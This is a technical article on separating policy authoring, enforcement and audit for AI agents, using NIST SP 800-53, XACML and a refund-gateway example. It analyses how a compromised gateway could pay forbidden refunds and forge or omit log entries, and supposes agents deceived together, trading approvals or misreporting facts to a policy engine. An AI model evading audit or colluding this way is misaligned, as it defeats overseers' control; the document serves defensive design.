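# Separation of duties in AI policy enforcement: keeping policy authoring, enforcement and audit in different trust boundaries

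## Policy, enforcement and audit: the parts of the system

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can both commit a violation and conceal it. Bookkeepers and banks relied on it long before computers, and security engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that act through tools such as commands, payments or calls to other systems. An agent can spend money or delete files with nobody watching, so organisations increasingly place software between the agent and the systems it acts on. This software checks each action against a policy, a set of machine-readable rules stating which actions the agent may take and under what conditions.

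The checking software is worth attacking because it usually holds powers that the agent lacks. If the same machine or administrator controls the checking software, the policy and the record of past actions, an attacker who compromises that machine or administrator gets control of all three. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this.

### From request to record

For example, an online shop might have an AI agent that issues about 1,000 refunds a day. The finance department has written a policy that caps each refund at 200 euros, and has signed it cryptographically with a private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The agent has no direct access to the payment system. Its requests pass through a gateway, which also writes a log.

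A customer returns a coat that cost 140 euros, and the agent requests a refund for that amount. The gateway holds the request and sends a description of it to a component that has the policy loaded. This component checks the policy's signature, looks up any facts it needs (such as what the customer paid), compares the amount with the policy's 200-euro limit and returns "permit". The gateway then forwards the request to the payment system, using a credential that the agent does not have, and logs the request, the policy version, the decision and the result. If the refund were 350 euros, the component would return "deny", and the gateway would log the refusal and send nothing to the payment system.

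Most of these parts have standard names, which engineers know mainly from *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), in which the industry consortium OASIS specifies a language for access rules. People write, approve, sign and publish policy at the policy administration point. The policy decision point compares a requested action with the policy and returns permit, deny or ask a person. The policy enforcement point, or enforcement point for short, sits in the path of the action and lets it through or blocks it. In the shop, the gateway is the enforcement point.

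The fourth part is the audit verifier, the party or system that checks the records of decisions and actions. It has no entry in the OASIS glossary. The standard's data flow begins with the writing of policy and ends when the enforcement point grants or refuses access.

| Part | In the refund example | What it needs to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy administration point | The finance department's policy editor | The private key that signs policy |
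| Policy decision point | The component that checks the amount against the cap | The public key, to check the signature |
| Enforcement point | The gateway in front of the payment system | The payment credential; the right to add log entries |
| Audit verifier | An auditor, or a program the auditor runs | Read access to the log and to the payment system's own records |

The right-hand column describes an ideal. An organization can use these names for its components and still keep the signing key on the gateway, or give the gateway permission to rewrite old log entries.

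Enforcement points come in many forms. Oracle's *XACML Policy Enforcement Point* documents one much like the shop's, a gateway that intercepts a request, queries the decision point, and passes or blocks the request accordingly. The decision point may be a separate service or code inside the gateway. OASIS wants the two to authenticate each other, because an impostor could otherwise send the enforcement point false decisions, and it lists "co-located code" as one way to do this. Co-location solves the impostor problem, but it also means that an attacker who takes over either component controls both.

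Besides yes and no, the standard has two other decision values, "NotApplicable" for a request that no policy covers and "Indeterminate" for one that the decision point could not evaluate. It has no value for asking a person. Engineers therefore have to choose what the gateway does when it gets no usable answer. Failing closed means blocking all actions when the component cannot work properly, so a day-long fault would mean a day without refunds.

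A decision can also carry obligations, which are operations the enforcement point must perform along with it, such as writing a log entry. Under the standard, an enforcement point must refuse access if it cannot fulfill an obligation, so a working gateway that is obliged to log refunds would not pay one it could not record. But the gateway then writes the record of its own work, so an audit verifier needs another source to check that record against. Comparing the enforcement point's records with records kept independently by the system it acted on is called reconciliation. Here, the verifier could use the payment system's list of completed refunds.

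AI agents mainly change what has to be controlled. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Traditional access control governs only the data. They call control over the other three "action control", which applies at the moment of action. They call the architecture that decides, enforces and records a "governance control plane", and present this vocabulary as their own rather than as settled usage. The term covers all three functions but doesn't specify whether one party controls them.

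### What counts as a trust boundary

A trust boundary separates two parts of a system if an attacker who takes control of one part gains no keys, accounts or write access in the other. A component is compromised when an attacker controls it and can use every key and permission it holds. To test whether a boundary separates the gateway from the policy editor, one assumes that the gateway is compromised and examines what is on it. There is no boundary if the gateway holds a copy of the signing key, a password for the editor's server, or write access to the folder from which the decision point loads both its policy and the public key it trusts.

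Architecture diagrams are a poor guide to trust boundaries. Suppose the shop runs its policy editor, gateway and audit program in separate containers on separate machines, but one cloud administrator account manages them all. An attacker with that account can copy the signing key, replace the gateway's code and rewrite the log. The three programs therefore share one trust boundary, even though a diagram would show them as separate boxes.

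Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, still a standard reference, defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and a "domain" as the set of objects that a principal can currently access directly. Authority belongs to the principal, which in practice is the account, and a program only exercises it. Two programs that run under the same account therefore have the same domain, even if their purposes differ.

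Indirect authority counts as well. In the same survey's example, finding out whether someone named O'Hara could get at file X starts with checking his own access. It also requires checking whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on up. For the shop, this search would include the account that deploys new versions of the gateway, the service that resets passwords, and anyone with a login for both the policy editor and the log server.

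A trust boundary may hold in only one direction. The team that installs software on the gateway can take control of it at any time, but an attacker who controls the gateway does not necessarily gain access to the team's own systems. A boundary forces an attacker to break in a second time, but it does not make the far side any more secure. If both sides run software with the same flaw, the second break-in may be quick.

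### Where the idea comes from

Bookkeepers distinguish four functions that one employee should not combine: authorising a transaction, having custody of the asset, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records. A clerk who both receives cheques and approves write-offs can pocket a payment and write off the debt. Banks applied the same principle to individual transactions, first with cheques that needed two signatures and later with "maker-checker" software, in which one employee enters a payment and another has to confirm it. The parts of an agent's control system correspond fairly well to the four bookkeeping functions. The policy administration point authorises in advance, the enforcement point has custody (it holds the payment credential), the log is the record, and the audit verifier reconciles. NIST SP 800-53, the main US government catalogue of security controls, also includes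 separation of duties, as control AC-5.

Computer security initially focused on making the check itself unbreakable. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for an expert panel, reported that commercial systems offered no adequate defence against a malicious user with a legitimate account, and that every team known to have tried to break into such a system had succeeded. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Together, the enforcement point and decision point in front of an AI agent are a reference monitor for actions.

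Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that people can be sure they have analyzed and tested it completely. Designers of agent systems could easily miss a consequence of the second requirement, which is that any program exempt from the check is part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. Anderson's example was a Honeywell operating system that ran mostly with its memory checks suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would preserve the principle, but the mechanism would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely. In the shop, a script that lets support staff pay urgent refunds directly would be the same kind of exemption.

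Tamper-proofness is the most important requirement here because Anderson made no provision for losing it. According to the report, if an attacker can alter the mechanism, "any hope of achieving security through it" is lost. Later accounts of the reference monitor added an audit trail but made the monitor responsible for protecting it, so the trail is only as reliable as the monitor.

Saltzer and Schroeder's survey described a principle for limiting this dependence, which they called separation of privilege and credited to a 1973 observation by Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The principle concerns only what must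 happen before an act, and separation of duties extends it to the record afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder were less hopeful about that record. They considered whether reliably detecting a break-in could replace preventing it, as with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can open only by leaving visible damage. Computer systems rarely used this approach, they observed, because a clever attacker could undo the damage and erase any record of tampering stored inside the system. This is a reason to keep the record, or at least a means of checking it, somewhere the attacker does not control.

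Separation of duties is easily confused with least privilege and defence in depth. Least privilege gives each program and person only the rights its job requires, whereas separation of duties concerns which rights no single person or program should hold together. Defence in depth uses several safeguards against the same attack, even if one administrator controls them all.

The bookkeeping tradition reached computer security in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published "A Comparison of Military and Commercial Data Security Policy". They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. In their model, users can change important data only through certified programs, whoever certifies a program may not run it, and each program writes enough to an append-only log for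 someone to reconstruct what it did. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held in response to the paper that October. A practical weakness of the model is that it relies heavily on the integrity of the application programs.

Nash and Poland examined a security product widely used for financial transactions. They found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duty, but met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria. A system can therefore separate duties without matching Clark and Wilson's model, so any judgement about separation has to rest on who can do what in that system.

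The names of the "points" come from network traffic management. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, had defined the decision point and the enforcement point by November 1997 in a draft, IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1997). Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000) published the framework under the same title. XACML adopted both terms, added the policy administration point and made the set common in access control.

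Under the XACML standard, the enforcement point depends on the decision point to evaluate policy correctly, and the decision point depends on the administration point to supply the right policy. Nothing in the authorization system depends on the enforcement point, but OASIS notes that the system works correctly only if the enforcement point enforces the decisions. The standard's list of threats includes the disclosure, replay, insertion, deletion and modification of messages between the parts, but it has no separate entry for an enforcement point controlled by an attacker.

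In the shop, this would be an attacker who controls the gateway, holds the payment credential and can add log entries. The finance department's signing key is elsewhere, and the signed policy still caps each refund at 200 euros. What can the attacker do, and who could notice?

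## What the NIST SP 800-53 controls require

US federal agencies have to choose their safeguards from SP 800-53, the catalogue published by NIST, the US standards institute, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. The fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, came out in 2020. Each control is a short requirement with a code such as AC-5. Many also have numbered enhancements, which an organisation can add where the basic text is too weak. The shop could check the catalogue to see whether its policy editor, gateway and log have to be controlled by different people.

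### AC-5 separates people

AC-5 has two clauses and no enhancements. The first requires the organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating. The second reads "Define system access authorizations to support separation of duties." The organisation chooses which duties to list, so the shop could separate entering supplier invoices from paying them, leave out everything to do with its refund agent, and still meet the first clause as written.

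In the explanatory discussion below the clauses, NIST says that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. So whoever manages permissions on the shop's gateway should not also manage its log. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so organisations should look at all those systems together. Doing so would reveal an employee with logins for both the policy editor and the log server.

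AC-5 refers to individuals and roles, never to software components. Neighbouring controls also address processes. AC-6, on least privilege, covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as users themselves. NIST recommends AC-3(15), which combines two kinds of access policy, partly because it helps stop one compromised user or process from compromising the whole system.

Suppose Maria writes the shop's refund policy and Jonas reviews the log. They have separate accounts, but the policy editor and the log both run on the gateway machine. The shop can show that it meets AC-5, even though an attacker who compromises the gateway gains both Maria's and Jonas's powers. An assessor could read "roles" to include the accounts that software runs under. AC-5's second clause would fit that reading well, but the control doesn't require it.

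### Controls that separate machines

Most of the requirements for separate machines come under AU-9, which covers the protection of audit information. The basic control requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. A log on the gateway could meet this requirement if file permissions kept ordinary users out, but the control's seven enhancements are more demanding.

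AU-9(2) comes closest to requiring a trust boundary. It requires the organisation to store audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited. NIST explains that this keeps a compromise of the audited system from also compromising the records. Separate hardware isn't enough if one administrator account controls both machines. The organisation also chooses how often to transfer the records. At the shop's rate of roughly 42 refunds an hour, hourly transfers would let an attacker on the gateway alter or remove about 42 entries before they left the machine.

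AU-9(7) requires audit records to be stored on a machine with a different operating system from the audited system, so a single flaw is less likely to give an attacker access to both. AU-9(1) requires write-once media such as recordable discs, and NIST excludes USB drives with a write-protect switch. Write-once media protect records only after they reach the audit trail, so a false entry from a compromised gateway would also be permanent. AU-9(3) adds cryptographic protection, such as signatures that reveal later changes.

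The other three enhancements restrict what people can do with logging and audit records. AU-9(4) lets only some privileged users manage logging, because people whose own actions are being audited might turn logging off or edit the records. NIST lists AC-5 as the related control for AU-9(4). AU-9(5) requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records, and AU-9(6) gives chosen privileged users read-only access to them.

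All of these protect records that already exist. If a compromised gateway pays a refund without logging it, AU-9 has no record of the refund to protect. The catalogue's nearest equivalent to reconciliation is AU-6(3), which correlates audit records from different repositories. It would help the shop only if the payment system's records were included.

AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action. This suits policy approval, since the finance department could not later deny having signed the 200-euro cap. It is less useful for the gateway, because an attacker who controls the gateway can sign with its key, and the evidence would correctly identify the gateway but not the attacker.

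AC-6(4) calls for separate processing domains, such as virtual machines whose users have no privileges on other machines or the underlying hardware. SC-3 isolates security functions from everything else, and SC-39 gives each running process its own execution domain. AC-25 requires a reference monitor that meets Anderson's three requirements, almost unchanged. CM-5 restricts who can change a system, which for the shop includes deploying a new version of the gateway. AC-3(2) requires two people to authorise chosen commands or actions.

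An organisation does not have to adopt the whole catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out three starting selections, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

| Control | In the refund example | Security baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 Separation of duties | Different people manage the gateway's permissions and its log | Moderate, high |
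| AC-3(2) Dual authorization | Two people approve any change to the 200-euro cap | None |
| AC-6(4) Separate processing domains | The decision point and the log collector run in different virtual machines | None |
| AC-25 Reference monitor | Every refund goes through the gateway, including urgent ones | None |
| AU-9(2) Separate storage | A log server on other hardware receives the gateway's entries | High |
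| AU-9(3) Cryptographic protection | The auditor can detect altered entries | High |
| AU-9(4) Restricted audit administrators | Gateway administrators cannot change the logging settings | Moderate, high |
| AU-9(5) Dual authorization | Two people approve the deletion of old entries | None |
| AU-9(6) Read-only access | Gateway administrators can read the log but not edit it | None |
| AU-9(7) Different operating system | The log server and the gateway run different systems | None |
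| AU-10 Non-repudiation | The finance department's signature proves that it approved the policy | High |
| CM-5 Access restrictions for change | Only named staff can deploy new gateway code | Low, moderate, high |
| SC-3 Security function isolation | The agent's code runs apart from the gateway and decision point | High |
| SC-39 Process isolation | The operating system keeps the gateway's memory apart from other programs | Low, moderate, high |

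The moderate baseline requires an organisation to separate duties among its staff and restrict who manages logging. The high baseline adds requirements to keep the log on another machine and protect it cryptographically. Dual authorization, a different operating system for the log and a reference monitor are in no baseline, so they are optional.

The baselines' assumptions also fit a compromised gateway poorly. NIST states that the baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time), so organisations that face either will probably need further controls. Leaving out insider threats is odd in the case of separation of duties, which exists largely to counter them.

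NIST also lets organisations replace a baseline control with others that give comparable protection, provided they record their reasons. A small organisation might use more frequent auditing, targeted training or stricter personnel screening instead of separating duties. This is reasonable for a company with three employees, but training and screening don't protect against compromised software, and auditing the gateway more often helps little if the auditor can read only the gateway's own log.

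These requirements have not changed since 2020. Release 5.2.0, which NIST issued on 27 August 2025, added one control and two enhancements and revised several others, but none in the table. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* states that the baselines also stayed the same.

### The roles in SP 800-207

NIST uses slightly different names in SP 800-207, its 2020 guidance on zero trust, where a system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any credential the session needs. Together they make up the policy decision point. The enforcement point has the same role as in XACML. For AI agents, Darapaneni and colleagues place the enforcement point at the tool call, where the shop has also put its gateway.

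Unlike the similarly named policy administration point, the policy administrator does not write policy. In the shop, the policy engine compares a refund with the cap. If the shop added a service that issued a one-time payment token for each permitted refund, that service would be the policy administrator.

SP 800-207 treats subversion of the decision process as a threat and recommends logging and auditing configuration changes to the policy engine and policy administrator. But its three core components don't include an auditor. A team could build all three and still leave the gateway's administrators in charge of the log, so it would also need AC-5 and AU-9.

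### When agents approve one another

According to NIST, separation of duties (AC-5) helps reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". When duties are split between two employees, a dishonest one needs the other's help, and the other may refuse or report the request. This makes fraud harder, but it doesn't prevent the two from conspiring.

This reasoning is less convincing for AI agents. Suppose the shop lets a second agent approve refunds of 200 to 1,000 euros, and both agents are copies of one language model. A customer's message that tricks the first agent into requesting an excessive refund may well trick the second, without any collusion between them.

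If, for example, two agents each wrongly accept one bad request in ten and their mistakes are independent, one bad request in a hundred gets past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, one in ten gets past both, and the second approval achieves nothing. Real pairs would probably fall somewhere in between.

Agents that can choose their approvers can also trade approvals, as people can. Agent A sends its requests to B, and B sends its own to A. Every log entry then shows two identities, so a program that checks only whether requester and approver differ will not detect the exchange. For dual authorization, NIST suggests rotating the duty among individuals to reduce the risk of collusion, but rotation helps little if all the approvers are copies of the same model.

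AC-5 relies on two parties with separate judgement and something to lose, but it can still apply to agents because the shop can change who approves. In AU-9(5), NIST describes dual authorization as the approval of two authorised individuals. On a strict reading, a second agent does not count, so the shop needs a person. Having a person approve refunds restores some independence, but it makes refunds slower and takes staff time.

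If the shop wants to keep an automated approver, it can use the test of independence in AC-4(27), a control for filters that inspect data passing between security domains. NIST defines independent filters as ones that use different code bases and supporting libraries and run as separate processes, such as two image filters built on different vendors' libraries. Two copies of one model would fail this test even with different instructions. Models from two developers might pass, although they could still share weaknesses if they were trained on similar data. The control doesn't cover approvals, so it applies here only by analogy.

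The shop can deal with routing by not letting agents choose their approvers. Under AC-5's second clause, it could deny requesting agents the right to approve and have the gateway assign each request to an approver. AU-10(3) attaches the reviewer's identity to whatever the reviewer released, and it allows automated reviewers that are separate from the release function. AU-10(4) checks that link before release, so that nobody can alter a request after approval. An auditor could then see which agent had approved a refund, but not whether it had judged the request differently from the agent that made it.

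### A rule against auditing one's own policy

A more thorough solution keeps language models out of approval altogether. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes this in AAM/5C, a reference model for running AI agents in large organisations. Agents propose actions, and a deterministic policy engine decides whether to permit them. Another component issues a token for each permitted action, and the enforcement point verifies the token. This division of roles resembles the one in SP 800-207.

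A deterministic engine always returns the same verdict for the same input, so an agent cannot argue it into a different one. But the agent can still give it false information. If the agent reports that a customer paid 180 euros for a 140-euro coat, the engine will approve the wrong refund. Goujon therefore requires components other than the agent to confirm the facts behind a decision. The shop's decision point would have to get the purchase price from the payment system.

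The model also separates two roles for the people behind the engine. A Policy Engineer drafts and tests policies, and a Policy Auditor examines the policies and how they are applied. The same person may not hold both roles over the same scope, but may hold them over different scopes if the organisation declares it. Otherwise, Goujon argues, one person would write the rule, control it and test that control, and nobody outside could rely on the result. AC-5 leaves the organisation to list the duties it wants to separate, whereas this rule specifies two.

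Agents have no write access to the policies. Any change that permits more, such as a higher refund cap, needs signatures from the Policy Auditor and from an Intent Architect, the person who sets the agents' objectives and limits. Either one alone can order a change that permits less, which takes effect immediately. Goujon reasons that refusing by default creates no new security risk. Refusing can still be expensive, since an attacker who stole one of these identities might be able to stop every refund.

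The double signature also means that the Policy Auditor later audits policies he or she approved, and people are rarely the best judges of their own approvals. Internal audit therefore reviews the approvals that the Policy Auditor has co-signed. The model has five human roles, each with a deputy, and on Goujon's own illustrative figures it reaches its target return in the central scenario only for systems with at least about 450 components. The shop would probably need something simpler.

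AAM/5C is so far only a proposal, described in a preprint by Goujon that has no peer review or measurements. Goujon calls the argument against collusion heuristic and concedes that an attacker could corrupt the system without stealing two human identities, by compromising the agent that governs the policy engine or a component that attests to its inputs. One planned test for actions that bypass the enforcement point would miss those that an agent gets a person or script to carry out under that person's or script's own identity. The role rule stops one person from writing a bad policy and then certifying it, but it does not protect against an attacker who controls the machine that applies the policy.

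### NIST's plans for AI agents

NIST has been developing AI overlays for the catalogue since 2025. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to COSIS, following an executive order directing federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. As of 20 October 2026, the page had no draft for either, only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

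In that outline, NIST (2026) puts agents last in a planned series of five publications. It intended to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The October page had no drafts from the series.

The outline shows how NIST might handle separation of duties. It assumes that an organisation has implemented the moderate baseline, and it adds only controls for risks specific to the type of AI. Its example controls and longer list of candidates include least privilege, access restrictions for change and process isolation, but not AC-5 or AU-9. If the agent overlay took the same approach, it would assume that duties are already separated and might not require the log to be on another machine, since AU-9(2) is not in the moderate baseline. This is only a guess, because NIST calls its list incomplete and plans to revisit the baseline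 assumption, and because a system that predicts machine failures or screens job applicants poses different risks from an agent that pays refunds.

### What an assessor can check

Under NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-53A, assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the mechanisms that implement a control. For AC-5, they would compare the organization's list of separated duties with the access rights in its systems. A pass means that the organization has assigned the duties to different people and that their access rights matched those assignments on the day of the assessment. The check might well catch an employee who can edit both the policy and the log.

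An attacker doesn't have to use the access rights that the assessor reviewed. The gateway may have a software flaw, or a developer may have copied the signing key onto it during a test and forgotten it. A claim that a system aligns with AC-5, which has been made for at least one published agent architecture, therefore describes how the system divides duties, not how well that division withstands an attack. A separate control, CA-8, covers penetration testing. It is only in the high baseline, although NIST has proposed it for the predictive AI overlay. To find out whether the shop's boundaries hold, a tester would have to start with full control of the gateway.

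## What a compromised enforcement point can and cannot do

An attacker who fully controls the shop's gateway can do anything the gateway could do with its payment credential and its log. Whether the damage goes further depends on what else shares the gateway's trust boundary.

An attacker in this position could try to do seven things:

- pay a forbidden refund now, such as 5,000 euros to the attacker's own account
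- block all refunds
- change the policy for other enforcement points, if the shop runs a gateway in each country and they all load policy from one editor
- keep control after the shop has wiped the gateway and rebuilt it
- alter old records, for example to remove traces of a trial run last week
- write false new records, for example by logging the 5,000-euro refund as 140 euros
- omit records, so that the log has no entry for the refund at all

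A forbidden refund costs the shop money immediately, but its total loss depends largely on what else the attacker can do. An attacker who can change policy everywhere can affect every gateway, and one who controls the records may be able to continue for months.

### Four ways to place the parts

The table compares four arrangements. In each, the attacker controls the gateway and everything else inside its trust boundary, but nothing outside it. "Detectable" means an audit verifier could discover the problem through reconciliation.

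| Placement | Pay a forbidden refund | Block all refunds | Change policy for other gateways | Keep control after a rebuild | Alter old records | Write false new records | Omit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authoring outside | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a copied payment credential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authoring and audit outside | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a copied payment credential | Not once they have left the gateway | Yes, but detectable | Yes, but detectable |
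| Decision outside too, and the payment system checks a signed, single-use authorisation | No, if the decision point checks the facts itself | Yes | No | Only to submit requests | Not once they have left the gateway | Yes, but detectable from two sources | Yes, but detectable from two sources |

If policy signing, enforcement and logging share one trust boundary, an attacker who compromises the gateway also gets the finance department's signing key and the log. Rebuilding the gateway may not help, because the clean gateway would load whatever policy the attacker had signed. Moving the gateway away from the agent doesn't change this. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the rules, secrets and log on a separate gateway host, where a manipulated agent can't reach them, but Kodathala acknowledges that a full compromise of that host defeats the design.

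Moving policy authoring outside the gateway stops an attacker who controls it from changing policy for other gateways. The finance department now keeps its private key on a machine the gateway cannot access. The attacker can still write a policy with a cap of 50,000 euros and send it to the other gateways, but they check the signature and reject the file. Rebuilding the compromised gateway also becomes more effective, because the clean gateway loads the genuine policy. But if the attacker copied the payment credential before the rebuild, it may still work from another machine, so the shop has to replace it too.

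A valid signature doesn't show that a policy is current. If the finance department once signed a cap of 500 euros and later lowered it to 200, the old file still has a valid signature, and an attacker who controls how policies reach the gateways could hold back the new one. In *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for signed permissions that work offline, interference with distribution can likewise delay or prevent the withdrawal of authority, but it can't create new authority. Version numbers and expiry dates limit the problem. A gateway that has loaded version 12 can refuse version 11, and a policy that expires after a day can't remain in force much longer than that.

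Moving the log and the audit verifier outside the gateway protects records that have already left it, provided the gateway can only add entries. An attacker who has compromised the gateway still controls what it writes from then on, and can sign those entries with the gateway's key. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), which proposes shared records for dealings between agents and businesses, acknowledges that an organisation in control of its own gateway can sign false statements.

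A verifier outside the gateway's boundary can now catch the false entry, because the payment system's list of completed refunds shows 5,000 euros while the gateway's log shows 140 euros or nothing. When the verifier was inside that boundary, the attacker could make it report that the two records matched. The verifier must also fetch the payment system's list directly, since the attacker could alter a copy that came through the gateway.

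Reconciliation has two weaknesses here. It happens after the money has gone, so if the verifier runs once a night, an attacker who starts just after a run has almost a full day before the next one. It also misses false entries that agree with the payment system. The attacker could refund 180 euros for a coat that nobody had returned, send the money to their own account, and log the amount and account correctly. The two lists would match and the refund would be under the cap. To catch this, the verifier would need another source, such as the warehouse's record of returned goods.

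Moving the decision point outside the gateway achieves little on its own. If the payment system pays whenever the gateway presents its credential, the attacker can ignore a "deny" from another machine as easily as one from the gateway itself. In *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), tool servers accept connections only from the enforcing proxy, which stops an agent from going around the proxy but leaves the servers dependent on it. The last row of the table therefore adds a second change, in which the payment system pays only if it receives an authorisation that the decision point has signed for that one refund.

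The attacker can then no longer get a forbidden refund through the gateway. A stolen payment credential is also less useful, because the attacker can submit requests with it but can't get money without an authorisation. The verifier gains a second source, the decision point's own records. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for limiting what agents can delegate, has the decision point refuse any action while the evidence store is unreachable. If the shop's decision point followed this rule and stored a record before signing, every paid refund would have a record that the gateway couldn't suppress.

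In all four arrangements, the attacker can block refunds by dropping the requests as they pass through the gateway. With an outside decision point, refunds also stop whenever that decision point is down.

### What signed policy does not prevent

Keeping the policy-signing key outside the enforcement point stops a compromised enforcement point from spreading forged policy, but it can still ignore the genuine policy. Only a check that the enforcement point does not control can then stop an action the policy forbids.

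Failing closed depends on the enforcement point's own code, so an attacker who controls that code can disable it. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, keeps signing keys and audit outside the enforcement point's boundary and nevertheless concludes that a breach of the enforcement point would lead to no actions being permitted. Sharma also concedes that an attacker who ran code inside the protected area would compromise policy merging and output filtering together. Outside keys and audit limit how far an attack can spread and how well it can be hidden, but they cannot block what a compromised gateway sends to the payment system.

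### A signed authorisation, step by step

The gateway first assembles the complete refund request, with the order number, receiving account, amount and currency, and nobody may change it after that. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* recommends freezing the full request, authorising it and then executing that same version. A signature over only part of the request is not enough. Silverlock points out that DPoP, a standard by which a client proves that it holds the key belonging to an access token, covers a request's web address and type but not its body. In the shop, a DPoP proof could show that the gateway had asked for a refund, but it would not prevent changes to the amount or the account.

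The decision point then checks the request against the policy. Besides the purchase price, it now has to get the customer's original account from the payment system and confirmation of the return from the warehouse, because a compromised gateway could misreport either as easily as an agent could. If it denies the request, it signs nothing.

If the decision point permits a request, it signs the request's exact contents together with a random identifier, an expiry time a few minutes away, and the name of the payment system the authorisation is for. The gateway passes the signed authorisation on but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

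*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the signature on an AI agent's payment leaves something out. The payments are in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. The user's wallet signs an authorisation, and an intermediary submits it to a blockchain. The token's program enforces only the fields that the wallet signed, so whoever holds the signature can choose the rest.

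The researchers attacked local copies of the deployed code, using 300 randomly generated payments for each combination of attack and signing method. One method fixed the amount, the deadline and the intermediary's identity but not the recipient, so a compromised intermediary could redirect all 300 payments. Another fixed the recipient and amount but not the order, so the attacker could present each of the 300 payments as settling a different order with the same price. This second attack failed every time once the researchers replaced a random number in the signed data with a cryptographic hash of the purchase terms.

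Within each group of 300, every result was the same because the code follows fixed rules. The experiment therefore shows how these signing methods work, not how often attackers exploit them. It didn't cover refunds, but the same problem could arise in the shop if the authorisation left out the receiving account. The attacker could then send a legitimate 140-euro refund to any account.

An exact match also rules out changes that look harmless. In an example from *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a pass for a refund of 40 units does not cover a later request for 30, even though the policy allows refunds of up to 60 units for the order. This way, the payment system never has to determine which changes are acceptable.

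Next, the payment system verifies the signature on the authorisation, compares every field with the refund it is about to make, and checks that the authorisation hasn't expired. It must already have the decision point's public key from a trusted source. Otherwise, the attacker could sign with a new key and attach the matching public key. *CATP* (2026), a protocol for authorising agents' actions and recording the evidence, warns that a key supplied inside a record can't establish who is entitled to sign.

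Goujon adds a check that the policy version and signing key behind a token are still current, so that an authorisation issued under a withdrawn policy no longer works. In Goujon's model the enforcement point makes these checks, which protects against a misbehaving agent. If the enforcement point itself is compromised, the payment system has to repeat them.

Finally, the payment system marks the authorisation's identifier as used in the same database transaction that records the refund. Without this step, the attacker could submit one authorisation for 140 euros ten times and receive 1,400 euros. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes signed decision records that the executing component can verify without contacting the policy engine each time. The component can check the signature, contents and expiry time this way, but it must also keep a record of used authorisations to distinguish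 a first use from a second.

Wang's design keeps that memory in a local database, where a gate near the agent marks each pass as used. Wang notes that two separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. If the shop's payment system ran in two regions, both would have to share one register of used identifiers, or each authorisation would have to name a single region. Wang also reports that the storage service in the tested version relied on an admission record supplied by the caller. Anyone with the service's access credential could have made up that record. That was acceptable in the test, which assumed a trusted caller, but in the shop the caller would be the compromised gateway.

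If the payment system uses an outside bank, a crash can still leave an authorisation used and a customer unpaid, because the database transaction might succeed and the transfer fail. The payment system must then be able to retry the same transfer safely. The delay from asking for a decision is less of a concern. In Wang's cloud experiment, 95% of last-minute approvals took no more than 25 milliseconds with one worker and 334 milliseconds with 32, which a shop making 1,000 refunds a day would hardly notice.

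A thief who copies an unused authorisation gains little if the signature fixes the order, amount and account, since the money can go only to the customer. The thief could still submit it at an inconvenient moment or hold it back. In a sample of 26,653 stablecoin authorisations, You et al. found that any holder of the signature could have redeemed 98.7%, though the median time left before expiry was about five minutes when the payment went through. Short expiry times are a sensible precaution for the shop as well.

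### If the decision point is compromised

An attacker who controls the decision point can sign an authorisation for a 5,000-euro refund, and the payment system will accept it. The signature proves which key approved the refund, but not that the approval followed the policy. The attacker still has to get a request to the payment system, perhaps by tricking the agent into making one, unless they also control the gateway and so don't need the agent.

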